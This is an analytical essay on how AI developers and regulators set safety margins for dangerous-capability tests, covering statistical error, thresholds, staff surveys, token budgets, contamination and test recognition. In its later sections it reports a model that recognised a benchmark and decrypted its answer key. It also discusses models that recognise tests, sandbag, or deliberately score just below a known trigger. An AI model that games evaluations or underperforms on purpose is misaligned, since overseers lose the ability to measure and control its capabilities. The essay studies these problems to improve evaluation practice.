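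A harder objection appears in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models also began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody credited AI coding assistants for that speedup, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. The same training method may therefore have given both companies a one-time speedup, with Anthropic's arriving later.

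If that is right, the old pace is a poor baseline, because it dates from before Anthropic had made full use of a method discovered by people. This would also help explain why METR's ratio fell to 1.4 when other developers' models were included. More benchmarks would measure the ratio more precisely but would not show what caused it. METR's interviews and internal data are better evidence of the cause, though their error is much harder to estimate.

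### What refits on 80% of the benchmarks leave out

All the slope errors above rely on Anthropic's published intervals, which may be too narrow. Anthropic computes them by fitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and taking the middle 95% of the resulting scores. Any two of these subsets share at least three quarters of their benchmarks, so they differ much less than two fresh sets of benchmarks would.

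Neither Anthropic nor METR has published a correction, but a simplified case shows roughly how large it would be. Suppose a model's score were the simple average of the capabilities implied by *n* separate benchmarks, and these capabilities had variance *s*². If Anthropic could repeatedly draw *n* fresh benchmarks of the same kind, the variance of the average would be *s*²/*n*.

A random subset containing a fraction *f* of the benchmarks has only *fn* of them, which would give a variance of *s*²/(*fn*) if they were fresh. But they come from a fixed set without repeats, which multiplies the variance by 1 − *f*. (When *f* is 1, every subset is the whole set and the average can't vary at all.) The result is

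variance between subsets = (*s*²/*n*) × (1 − *f*)/*f*.

For *f* = 0.8, the last factor is 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Its square root is 1/2, so the subset scores vary only half as much as scores from fresh benchmarks would. An interval taken directly from the subset scores should therefore be twice as wide. With 50% subsets, the factor would be 1 and no correction would be needed.

Doubling the width of the interval for Mythos 5.1 would change it from 158–169 to about 154–176. The standard error would rise from 2.8 points to 5.5. The error of a slope between two models half a year apart would rise from 7.9 points a year to nearly 16, about as large as the old pace. In the example with a year of new models and a trigger ratio of 1.5, the risk of each kind of mistake would rise from 4% to 19%.

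This calculation assumes that the benchmarks are independent and resemble a random draw from all those that Anthropic could have used. If some benchmarks are related, as tasks within a test often are, even the doubled interval would be too narrow. If Anthropic cared only about the benchmarks it already has, there would be no sampling error to estimate. The calculation also assumes that Anthropic did not rescale its intervals, and Anthropic does not mention doing so when it describes them.

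The most doubtful assumption is that the score is a simple average of benchmark results. The same factor holds approximately for more complicated fits if no small group of benchmarks dominates the result, but there are signs that one does. If the Mythos 5.1 score were a simple average of 46 benchmarks, its published interval would imply that the capability estimates from individual benchmarks have a standard deviation of about 37 points, which is more than the 32-point rise from Sonnet 3.5 to Mythos 5.1. Either a few very hard benchmarks largely determine the score, or the whole scale stretches from one refit to the next. Only stretching would partly cancel in a slope ratio. Doubling the interval is therefore a rough guide, and the right correction could be larger or smaller.

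With only 100 refits, each end of the interval also depends on the two or three most extreme results. Anthropic could fix this with little compute by running a few thousand refits. It could also draw the benchmarks with replacement, as METR does with its tasks, or publish the slope ratio from every refit. The ratios would show in how many refits progress was more than double the old pace, while accounting for the errors that the models share.

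### A determination based on expected progress

In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

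With errors of the size derived above, an estimate of 1.97 can't be distinguished from 2. Treating an estimate just under 2 as a reason not to act therefore leaves no safety margin. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

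On 10 November, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it relied on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the card covers one model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

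In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes the decision made about the model only days after METR's estimate of 1.9. METR (2026) had found in its own tests that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

The policy's words "observe or expect" allow Anthropic to act before a year of data has stabilized the slope estimate, which provides some of the protection of a safety margin. But outsiders can't calculate a standard error for a forecast, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

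## What margins do developers and regulators use now?

Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Commission all call for some caution before a model reaches a danger level. None of their frameworks quantifies random error or specifies how large a margin to leave for it. Any margins they include are mostly for other things, such as progress between tests.

### Google DeepMind's buffer for progress

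Google DeepMind calls its capability thresholds critical capability levels. Its tests have alert thresholds below these levels, and the company calls the gap a "safety buffer". Because models keep improving, the buffer is meant to keep a model that scores below the alert threshold today from reaching the critical level before the company tests again. If progress speeds up, the company can test more often or lower the alert threshold. In 2025, Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for a cyberattack capability but not the critical level itself.

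A buffer that covers progress between tests must be larger to cover random error as well. In the running example of 100 tasks and a danger level of 50%, if models gain 10 points between tests, a 10-point buffer puts the alert threshold at 40%. A model with a true score of exactly 40% then has a 46% chance of scoring below the threshold and raising no alert. The next test would almost certainly raise one, but by then the model would have reached the danger level. Allowing for this progress and limiting the risk of a missed alert to 5% lowers the threshold to 32%.

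*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says that Google DeepMind applies safeguards before a model reaches a critical capability level, as part of normal development. In April 2026 the company added "tracked capability levels" in some domains to spot less extreme risks sooner. Both measures reduce the harm from a missed alert. Neither comes with a score or an error estimate, so outsiders can't tell how much random test error they allow for.

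### The safety margin in the EU Code of Practice

Of the four, only the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* explicitly requires a margin. It is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign it must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, then decide whether each risk is acceptable, "incorporating a safety margin".

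Measure 4.1 says the margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and allow for uncertainty in three areas:

- the sources of the risk, for example if the model becomes more capable after the assessment;
- the assessment itself, for example if the testers failed to draw out the model's full ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past;
- the safeguards, for example if someone gets around them.

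Random error belongs under the second heading, although the measure doesn't mention it. The code's glossary suggests most of what a developer would need to calculate it, including large samples, measures of statistical power, repeated runs under different conditions, and reports of how well graders agree. Measure 7.2 requires developers to give the EU's AI Office details of the margins they used. But the code doesn't direct them to derive the margin from the error, so a developer could choose any margin it could justify. The AI Office could largely fix this by asking each developer for the standard error behind its margin.

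The code comes closest to a statistical rule when it lets developers skip some duties for a model that is no riskier than an older one already judged safe. The new model must score no higher than the old one on every relevant benchmark, "within a negligible margin of error". Developers must also allow for measurement errors with "a sufficiently wide safety margin".

Those two phrases can conflict. If the two models are equally capable, the new one has about an even chance of scoring higher on any one benchmark. On five independent benchmarks, it has only about a 3% chance of scoring higher on none of them. Some tolerance is therefore necessary, but it also lets through models that really are more capable.

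Suppose a developer decides that a true gain of 3 points would be too much, and compares the new model with the old one on a 1,000-question benchmark where both score near 50%. If their errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is 2.2 points. To limit the risk of missing a 3-point gain to 5%, the developer needs a margin of 3.7 points, so the new model would have to score at least 0.7 points *below* the old one. The margin would be smaller in practice because both models answer the same questions, which cancels some of the error. Even so, a "negligible" error on a benchmark of ordinary length can be as large as the gain the developer is looking for.

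### OpenAI's indicative thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests, which are scores chosen in advance to show that a model may have reached a dangerous capability. Further evidence can include expert red-teaming or trials with human participants. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and advises the company's leaders.

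An indicative threshold could include a margin if OpenAI set it low enough, but the framework gives no rule for doing so. When the evidence was unclear, the company has sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold. It released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 with the safeguards for "High" biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm.

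### Anthropic's rule-out tests

Anthropic used to rely on tests whose tasks were easier than the dangerous ones. A model that can't finish a set of short research tasks surely can't replace a researcher, so a low score rules that danger out. This builds in a margin, because a model should pass the test well before it becomes dangerous. But a pass is only weak evidence that a model is dangerous, and once models pass routinely, the test can no longer rule the danger out.

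Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had roughly reached that point. Some of its scores were very close to the thresholds Anthropic had set.

| Test | Line | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hard programming problems solved, out of 45 | 22.5 | 21.24 |
| Self-contained AI research tasks | 0.60 | 0.612 |
| Influenza virology task, best of five | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The system card gives enough detail about the programming test to estimate a margin. The rule averages ten runs over the 45 problems. If the problems' difficulty is spread evenly, the standard error is about 2.1 problems and the margin is 3.5, which puts the trigger at 19 problems solved. Opus 4.6 scored 21.24, above the trigger. A model exactly at the threshold would score that low or lower more than a quarter of the time, so the result is little evidence that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold. The result did not affect Anthropic's precautions,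 because it had already adopted the ones tied to this threshold.

On the virology task, a score under 50% ruled the danger out, a score over 80% ruled it in, and anything between called for more evidence. This is a sensible design for a noisy test, because a 30-point zone is wide enough to keep false alarms and missed dangers to 5% each with only about 30 independent pass-or-fail tasks. But Anthropic doesn't base the width on the test's random error, and a single long task with related parts may be much noisier than 30 separate ones.

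One biology trial by Anthropic put the burden of proof on showing that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic gave some of 20 biologists with PhDs access to the model and the rest only the internet, and asked them for detailed plans for new biological workflows. It decided beforehand to count the result as a crossing only if the groups differed significantly and at least some participants fully succeeded. The group with the model scored roughly twice as high as the other, but no plan fully convinced the experts, so the second condition decided the outcome. The first condition tends to clear the model when the trial is small. With ten people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of finding a significant difference only if the true difference is about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large.

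Anthropic's practice of counting the highest score among several versions of a model also adds caution. For Opus 4.6, it tested versions from different points in training. In the running example, suppose four equally capable versions are exactly at the danger level and each attempts a separate set of 100 new tasks. All four would score below 50% only about 4% of the time, so acting on the highest score gives a developer the same protection as an 8-point margin on one test. If all four attempt the same tasks and difficulty ranges evenly, the risk is about 12%, still far below the 46% for a single version tested without a margin. Anthropic doesn't say how many versions took each test, so outsiders can't work out how much protection this gave.

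### What 16 answers can exclude

With most of the automated tests saturated, Anthropic based its decision on a survey. Its policy at the time set a threshold at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher. Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could probably replace such a researcher within three months, given better scaffolding and tools.

At first, 11 of the 16 thought it unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Several of the five who said yes had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with help. Anthropic went back to all five and found that each had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection, which left none of the 16 saying yes.

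Anthropic had not set the number of yes answers that would count as crossing the threshold, but it expected a model at the threshold to get many of them, across most kinds of work. If the threshold is half the staff, 16 answers give a standard error of 12.5 points and a margin of 20.6, so the trigger is 29.4%, or five yes answers. The first round had exactly five. Under the ordinary margin rule, the model would therefore have reached the trigger before the follow-up and fallen below it afterward.

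The follow-up may well have corrected real misunderstandings. But the system card describes no similar check on the 11 people who said no, some of whom could have made the opposite mistake. If a company rechecks only the worrying answers, its remaining errors will tend to understate the risk.

Even the final count excludes less than it seems to. The table assumes that Anthropic chose the 16 at random.

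| Share of all staff who would say yes | Chance that 16 people all say no |
|---|---|
| 5% | 44% |
| 10% | 19% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 30% | 0.3% |

By the usual 95% standard, 16 noes rule out only the possibility that more than 17% of the staff would say yes. That is enough if the danger begins when a model could replace half the staff, but not if it begins when a model can take over one kind of research that occupies a tenth of them, which would take 29 unanimous noes to rule out. Colleagues also talk to each other and use the model in similar ways, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. If those errors have a correlation of 0.2, 16 answers carry about as much information as four independent ones, and four noes would be weak evidence even against the possibility that half the staff would say yes.

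Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the risk from automated research as very low, on the grounds that Opus 4.6 could not easily automate even an entry-level researcher's job. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that both the capability judgment and the risk judgment depend mainly on the same survey of 16 people. METR (2026) also published its original review, which covers the version of the report it first received, and recommends that readers use that review.

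In its system card, Anthropic calls the case more tenuous than for any earlier model and admits that "the margin to the threshold is unclear".

### CoBench and the 85% bar

Anthropic has since built a harder test, CoBench, from problems that its engineers solved. The model gets the code, logs and internal messages as they stood at the time and has to find the root cause. An AI grader then compares the model's answer with the cause the engineers found. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic expects a model that could fully replace its research staff to score at least 85%, and perhaps much higher.

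This danger level is expressed as a number, which is rare. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August 2026 report, gives scores of 54.8% for Claude Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model known as Model 2. The margin depends on how many problems the test contains. The table assumes independent problems, one attempt at each, perfect grading and a 5% risk of failing to detect that a model has crossed the threshold.

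| Problems | Margin in points | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 11.7 | 73% |
| 50 | 8.3 | 77% |
| 100 | 5.9 | 79% |
| 400 | 2.9 | 82% |

Model 2 is 22 points below the bar, so on these assumptions even 25 problems would be enough to show that it is below. Random error from the choice of problems currently hardly matters on CoBench.

Grading errors matter more. Suppose the grader passes 85% of right answers and fails 95% of wrong ones, like the grader in the earlier example. A model that truly solved 85% of the problems would then get a reported score of 73%. On a test of 50 problems, the trigger would fall to 62.7%, and Model 2 would narrowly reach it. The correction is unnecessary if Anthropic already allowed for its grader's errors when it chose the 85% bar. Anthropic could settle the question by having engineers check a sample of the grades.

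New models could soon pass the bar. Model 2 scored 12.5 points higher than Mythos 5, and two more gains of that size would be enough.

The results also don't always match what staff notice in their work. Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic's impression was that Mythos 5.1 was more useful for this kind of job. The lower score is possibly because Mythos 5.1 ran shorter investigations for the same budget. Mythos 5 scored below the older Mythos Preview, even though Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had left out the problems Mythos Preview solves reliably, which should have lowered Mythos Preview's score the most. A gap of 4.5 points could easily be noise on a test of 100 problems, but it could also mean that CoBench measures something narrower than the ability to replace a researcher.

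### Safeguards when a crossing can't be ruled out

For biological weapons, Anthropic has mostly stopped trying to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. The lower of its two thresholds is the ability to significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. According to the Mythos 5.1 system card, it is difficult to say with full confidence whether the model reaches this threshold, so Anthropic treats it as if it does. The safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous requests and controls against theft of the model.

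Anthropic did something similar for automated research. After Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a report on the risk of sabotage by each more capable frontier model, though its policy required one only for models above the threshold. Compliance therefore no longer depended on a subjective judgment about whether a model had crossed the threshold.

A developer who adopts safeguards unless a test rules out the danger is applying an unquantified safety margin, following the same logic as the margin formula. The protection depends on what evidence the developer accepts as ruling out the danger. If 16 answers are enough, the margin is small, and the policy doesn't show how small.

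It also depends on the precaution being practical. In announcing Version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026, Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity". Models in this zone pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can't argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that it is high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and stronger models are out before such trials finish.

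Anthropic could accept that ambiguity because the cost of these safeguards was reasonable. It warned that one company might find it impossible to carry out alone the measures its earlier policy had planned for higher levels. Because it was uncertain, it also had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. A developer can switch on a filter without being sure it is necessary, but it will need a better reason than an inconclusive test for a pause that costs billions or works only if competitors join in. The unquantified margin is therefore likely to shrink as precautions become more expensive, and the worst dangers call for the most expensive ones.

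Anthropic chose what it called "a wider safety margin" for the classifiers that block cyberattacks in Claude Fable 5.1, knowing that they would also block some harmless work.

### Fixed numbers or judgment?

Opus 4.6 is a good example of why developers prefer judgment to test scores alone. It passed most of the thresholds Anthropic had set for short research tasks, and its best result in one code-optimisation test exceeded the level Anthropic equates with 40 hours of expert work. Yet staff reported that it lost track of large codebases, struggled to revise its plans, and could not manage a week of ordinary ambiguous work. If Anthropic had relied only on the scores, it would have treated the model as a replacement for a researcher. By September 2026, Anthropic had stopped running these tests on new models and gave most weight to what its staff saw in daily use.

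Software updates can also change test scores. When Anthropic updated the software for a virology test, Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, which reversed their order. This made no difference here because both models scored far above the expert average of 22%. If the danger threshold had been 57%, Opus 5 would have crossed it only before the update and Mythos 5 only after.

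The main objection to relying on judgment is that the people judging want to release the model. Mowshowitz argues that the point of committing in advance is to keep the commitment even when a result seems not to count, because a company in a hurry will find reasons to dismiss the result. He accepts that rules must sometimes be loosened, since a company that could never relax a rule would avoid making strict ones, but he wants much stronger justification for changing a rule while a decision is pending. He thinks Anthropic's and OpenAI's release decisions so far look good, so he objects mainly to relying on that record.

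Moving a danger threshold can cancel a safety margin entirely. In one trial, experts used Anthropic's model to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and the company counted their critical mistakes. Fewer mistakes indicated a more capable model. Anthropic first set the threshold at an average of 4.5 mistakes out of a possible 18, then moved it to 1.8 after more analysis and advice from experts. The group using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 mistakes, which was fairly close to the old threshold but well short of the new one. Anthropic reasoned that even a few mistakes would stop someone in a real laboratory, and that may be right. Still, the change made the threshold less cautious by 15 percentage points, nearly twice the margin in the running example.

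Developers' judgments about risk also have random error, which developers don't report. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes Anthropic's decision in August to raise its stated level of risk as "genuinely contested", with senior people on both sides. A slightly different group, or the same group a month later, might have decided the other way. A developer could estimate this error as it would for graders, by giving the same evidence to two panels that don't confer and measuring how often they disagree.

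The strongest arguments for using judgment concern tests that make a model look more dangerous than it is. They don't justify using judgment to clear a model when a test can't. A developer could set a fixed trigger score at which precautions always apply, and let its staff add precautions below that score but not remove them above it. This would cause some needless precautions, as it would have with Opus 4.6, and the developer would have to replace each test before it saturated. But the margin in the trigger would then hold even when staff were in a hurry.

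## Which errors does a margin for noise leave uncovered?

The main objection to relying on a margin for noise is that the largest errors in capability tests are systematic, so a developer could calculate the margin correctly and still miss a dangerous model. Biased graders cause some of these errors. Others can arise when evaluators give the model less computing power or worse tools than users will, when the model has seen the tasks in training, or when it recognises a test and behaves differently. Some of these errors are larger than the 8.2-point margin in the running example, where the danger level is 50% and the trigger is 42%.

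### Smaller budgets and weaker tools

Evaluators usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task to keep tests affordable. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much capability evaluators miss because of these limits. The team, mostly from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), gave six models far more tokens than usual and let them submit answers repeatedly. The table shows the average gain compared with the usual limit.

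| Test | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

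A small budget lowers the score, which makes the test more likely to miss a dangerous model. If the test in the running example understated ability by 11.7 points, a model at the danger level would average 38.3%. The 42% trigger would then miss it about 75% of the time instead of 4%.

The gains on the two programming tests are small because evaluators already use large budgets for them. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on these tests by about 25%.

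The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also counted a task as solved if any submission was right, which overstates the gain for a user who can't recognise the right answer. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points when the software gave the model feedback on whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when it didn't. The higher figure is the better guide for hacking, where attackers can tell when an attack has worked.

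Hacking tests seem especially sensitive to the token budget. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. If the danger level were 20%, the trigger on 100 tasks would be about 13%, so such a model would probably score below the trigger at 2 million tokens despite being well past the danger level at 50 million.

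AISI also found that each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of points. In its example, that would be 5.4 points, so the 6.6-point margin for a danger level of 20% covers little more than one doubling. If the price of tokens halved after the test, attackers could afford that doubling at no extra cost, and the same model would become more dangerous.

The same problem affects time horizons. For the newest models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million lifts AISI's estimate of the 80% horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14 hours. That is 2.8 doublings, more than the 2.07-doubling margin calculated earlier for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. AISI computes its published error bands by resampling tasks and runs at 2.5 million tokens, so the bands don't include this error.

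Better tools can matter even more. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of one kind of software vulnerability. With a new scaffold, it exploited 71% on a single attempt. They argue that tests can show what a model can do, but not the limit of its abilities. They concede that, for misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of the model than attackers can. The argument is stronger for a model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no evaluator found.

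The error from too small a token budget is the easiest of these to fix. An attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000. Evaluators can raise the budget until the score stops rising, although McFadyen and colleagues found that the scores of all ten models tested on AISI's hacking tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens.

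### Tasks the model has seen before

Many public tests reuse old problems whose solutions are online, so a model's training data may include the answers. Researchers call this contamination, and it raises scores.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, measured the effect by disguising the code in SWE-Bench-Verified. They reworded the problems, renamed files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote parts of it without changing what it did. The scores of four models fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Disguised code might be harder to work with, so they also disguised problems that were newer than the models. Scores on those did not fall, which is good evidence that familiarity had raised the original scores.

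OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, out of 500 in the benchmark. If it solved all 31 from memory, contamination added 6.2 percentage points to its score. In one case, the hidden checks required a setting called `edit_only` that the task never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from the software's release notes.

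Faulty checks push scores the other way. OpenAI's audit found about 82 tasks with flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible. If nobody could pass those tasks without knowing their hidden details, the highest honest score would be about 84%. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that the top score had reached 97% by September 2026, so that model must have passed at least 67 of the 82, either by remembering the hidden details or by guessing them very well.

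Contamination may be a shrinking problem. In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated which tasks each model had probably seen. Removing those tasks lowered scores by 40% of their original value in 2023, but by only 5% in 2025. At a score of 50%, a 5% drop is 2.5 points, well within the 8.2-point margin. Chen and colleagues may have found a larger effect because their disguise removes all familiarity with the code, including general knowledge of a famous project. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reports many opportunities for contamination but fewer confirmed cases, which is another reason for caution.

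In a danger test, contamination mainly causes false alarms. If it adds 10 points, a model with a true score of 30% averages 40%, and its chance of reaching the 42% trigger rises from 1% to 38%. A false alarm is the safer error, but contamination also gives a developer an excuse to dismiss a high score as memorisation.

Private tasks protect against memorisation better than repaired public tasks do. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or retired 480 of the original 731 tasks, but models may still have memorised the solutions, which were public before the models came out.

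### Models that recognise the test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, a model would in effect pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The newest model in each commercial family did best. But a model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted or change its behaviour as a result, and the study did not measure either.

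A model that recognises a test can raise its score by using that knowledge to cheat. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* describes an example from BrowseComp, a web research test with 1,266 problems. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the test's code online and decrypted the answer key. Including ordinary leaks, Anthropic found 11 affected problems. Correcting for them lowered the reported score from 86.81% to 86.57%, a change of about a quarter of one standard error.

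A model could also lower its score by deliberately doing badly, which researchers call sandbagging. No reliable figure exists for the size of this effect in ordinary danger tests. Anthropic found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6, but it warned, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, that a subtle enough form "could easily go undetected".

Sandbagging is hard to measure because evaluators have to compare the score with the model's real ability, which they may not know. *Propensities Please* (2026) avoids this problem by asking harmless questions with and without a note that presents them as part of a dangerous-capability test. It then considers only the questions the model answered correctly without the note. If the model fails many more of these with the note than it would by chance, it is probably holding back. The method works only if the model does its best on questions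 that look ordinary.

No margin can protect against a model that has learned what the trigger is and deliberately scores below it. If the developer lowers the trigger from 42% to 30%, the model can lower its score from 41% to 29%.

### An uncertain danger level

A second objection is that nobody has measured which score corresponds to real harm. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models capability thresholds instead of levels of risk, partly because data on actual harm are lacking.

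Test tasks also only stand in for the dangerous ones. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that failing the test is reassuring only if a model must be able to do the test tasks before it can do the dangerous ones. That condition may fail because an attacker might find a route that the test's writers did not think of.

Suppose the experts in the running example think the danger level is 50%, but their estimate has a standard error of 10 points. Combined with the test's standard error of 5 points, the total is

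√(5² + 10²) = 11.2 points.

Uncertainty about the danger level accounts for 80% of the combined variance, so even a test with no random error would reduce the combined standard deviation only from 11.2 points to 10. The table gives the margins that leave a 5% chance of missing a crossing.

| Tasks | Danger level known exactly | Danger level uncertain by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 | 18.4 |
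| 400 | 4.1 | 17.0 |
| Endless | 0 | 16.4 |

An uncertainty of 10 points in the danger level is realistic. Anthropic moved the danger level in a virus-planning trial by the equivalent of 15 points when it changed its limit on critical mistakes. If the danger level in the running example were really 35%, the 42% trigger would miss a model at that level 91% of the time.

The calculation therefore supports a larger margin, but a larger margin would cause many more false alarms. An 18.4-point margin puts the trigger at about 32%. If the danger level really is 50%, a model with a true score of 35% would set off that trigger 77% of the time, compared with 9% for a trigger at 42%.

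Developers could estimate the uncertainty in the danger level by having experts set it separately and measuring how much they disagree, as they would with graders. This would not reveal a mistake that all the experts share.

### How far the reactor comparison holds

Reactor technicians check their instruments against known standards, and engineers derive the reactor's safety limits from accident analysis. AI evaluators have no reference model with a certified ability of 50%, and no analysis that shows what happens when a model exceeds that score.

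The systematic errors in AI tests change from one model to the next, so a correction based on last year's model may be too small for this year's. Newer models are better at recognising tests, and they gain more from large token budgets. AISI found that time horizons on its hacking tasks rose about 60% more steeply when it measured them at 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. Past calibrations are more useful for predicting the errors of a reactor's instruments, because a reactor's power is the same physical quantity every year.

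A test can also be too easy to measure a model's full ability. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in AISI's hacking suite, which take a person up to 12 hours, so the suite can't measure how far beyond those tasks their abilities extend.

Much of the reactor method still works. Developers can set the trigger in advance, list every source of error, and combine random errors and known biases as reactor engineers do. If a developer knows that its small budget lowers scores by 11.7 points and can't increase it, the trigger becomes 50 − 11.7 − 8.2, or about 30%.

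The 5% risk of a missed crossing is correct only if the danger level is right and the developer has allowed for any systematic error in the test.

Bova and colleagues provide a way to think about errors that only push the result down. In their model, each test can detect a certain level of danger, and the overall result is the highest level that any test detects. This result can fall short of the true level but can't exceed it. If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, the chance that the result falls short by more than *d* is

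e^(−*rd*),

where *r* measures how sensitive the tests are. The average shortfall is 1/*r*, and 5% of shortfalls are more than three times the average. An average shortfall of 5 points would therefore need a 15-point margin. But Bova and colleagues acknowledge that sensitivity is hard to estimate, and their formula assumes that the shortfall varies by chance. If every test used the same weak scaffold, they could all fall short together.

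### Does an exact margin help or mislead?

The best argument for calculating the margin is that evaluators can measure random error and work out how many tasks they need to reduce it. They also need to know the size of the random error to detect systematic error. Suppose evaluators look for an 11.7-point budget effect by testing a model on 100 tasks at the small budget and another 100 at the large budget. The difference between the scores would have a standard error of about 7 points, so they would find a statistically significant effect only about 40% of the time. With 400 tasks at each budget, they would find one about 90% of the time. Using the same tasks at both budgets would raise the detection rate further.

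On this view, the margin for random error is a minimum, and developers should add to it for any bias that lowers the score. Contamination raises the score, but it would be a good reason for a smaller margin only if the developer had measured it on the same test with the same model.

Critics worry that an exact-looking margin gives false confidence. Barnett and Thiergart warn that evaluations can create "a false sense of security", and OpenAI says flawed evaluations can misrepresent the case that a model is safe. In the running example, if the test understates ability by 11.7 points, a developer who reports a 5% risk has a real risk of about 75%.

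A longer test makes this worse. Quadrupling the test to 400 tasks shrinks the margin to 4.1 points and raises the trigger to 46%. If the 11.7-point error remains, the test misses a model at the danger level 99.9% of the time.

Even an inadequate margin is better than none. Without one, the trigger would be at 50%, and the 100-task test would miss the same model 99% of the time. But it is a mistake to treat the 5% as the whole risk, or to shrink the margin for a longer test before checking for bias.

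Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their tests, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. A developer would then have to state, beside the 5%, what budget the model had, whether the tasks could have been in its training data, and what evidence shows that it performed as well as it could. But Barnett and Thiergart think developers can't yet justify many of these assumptions, so a regulator who applied the rule strictly might have to halt development even when every score was far below its trigger.
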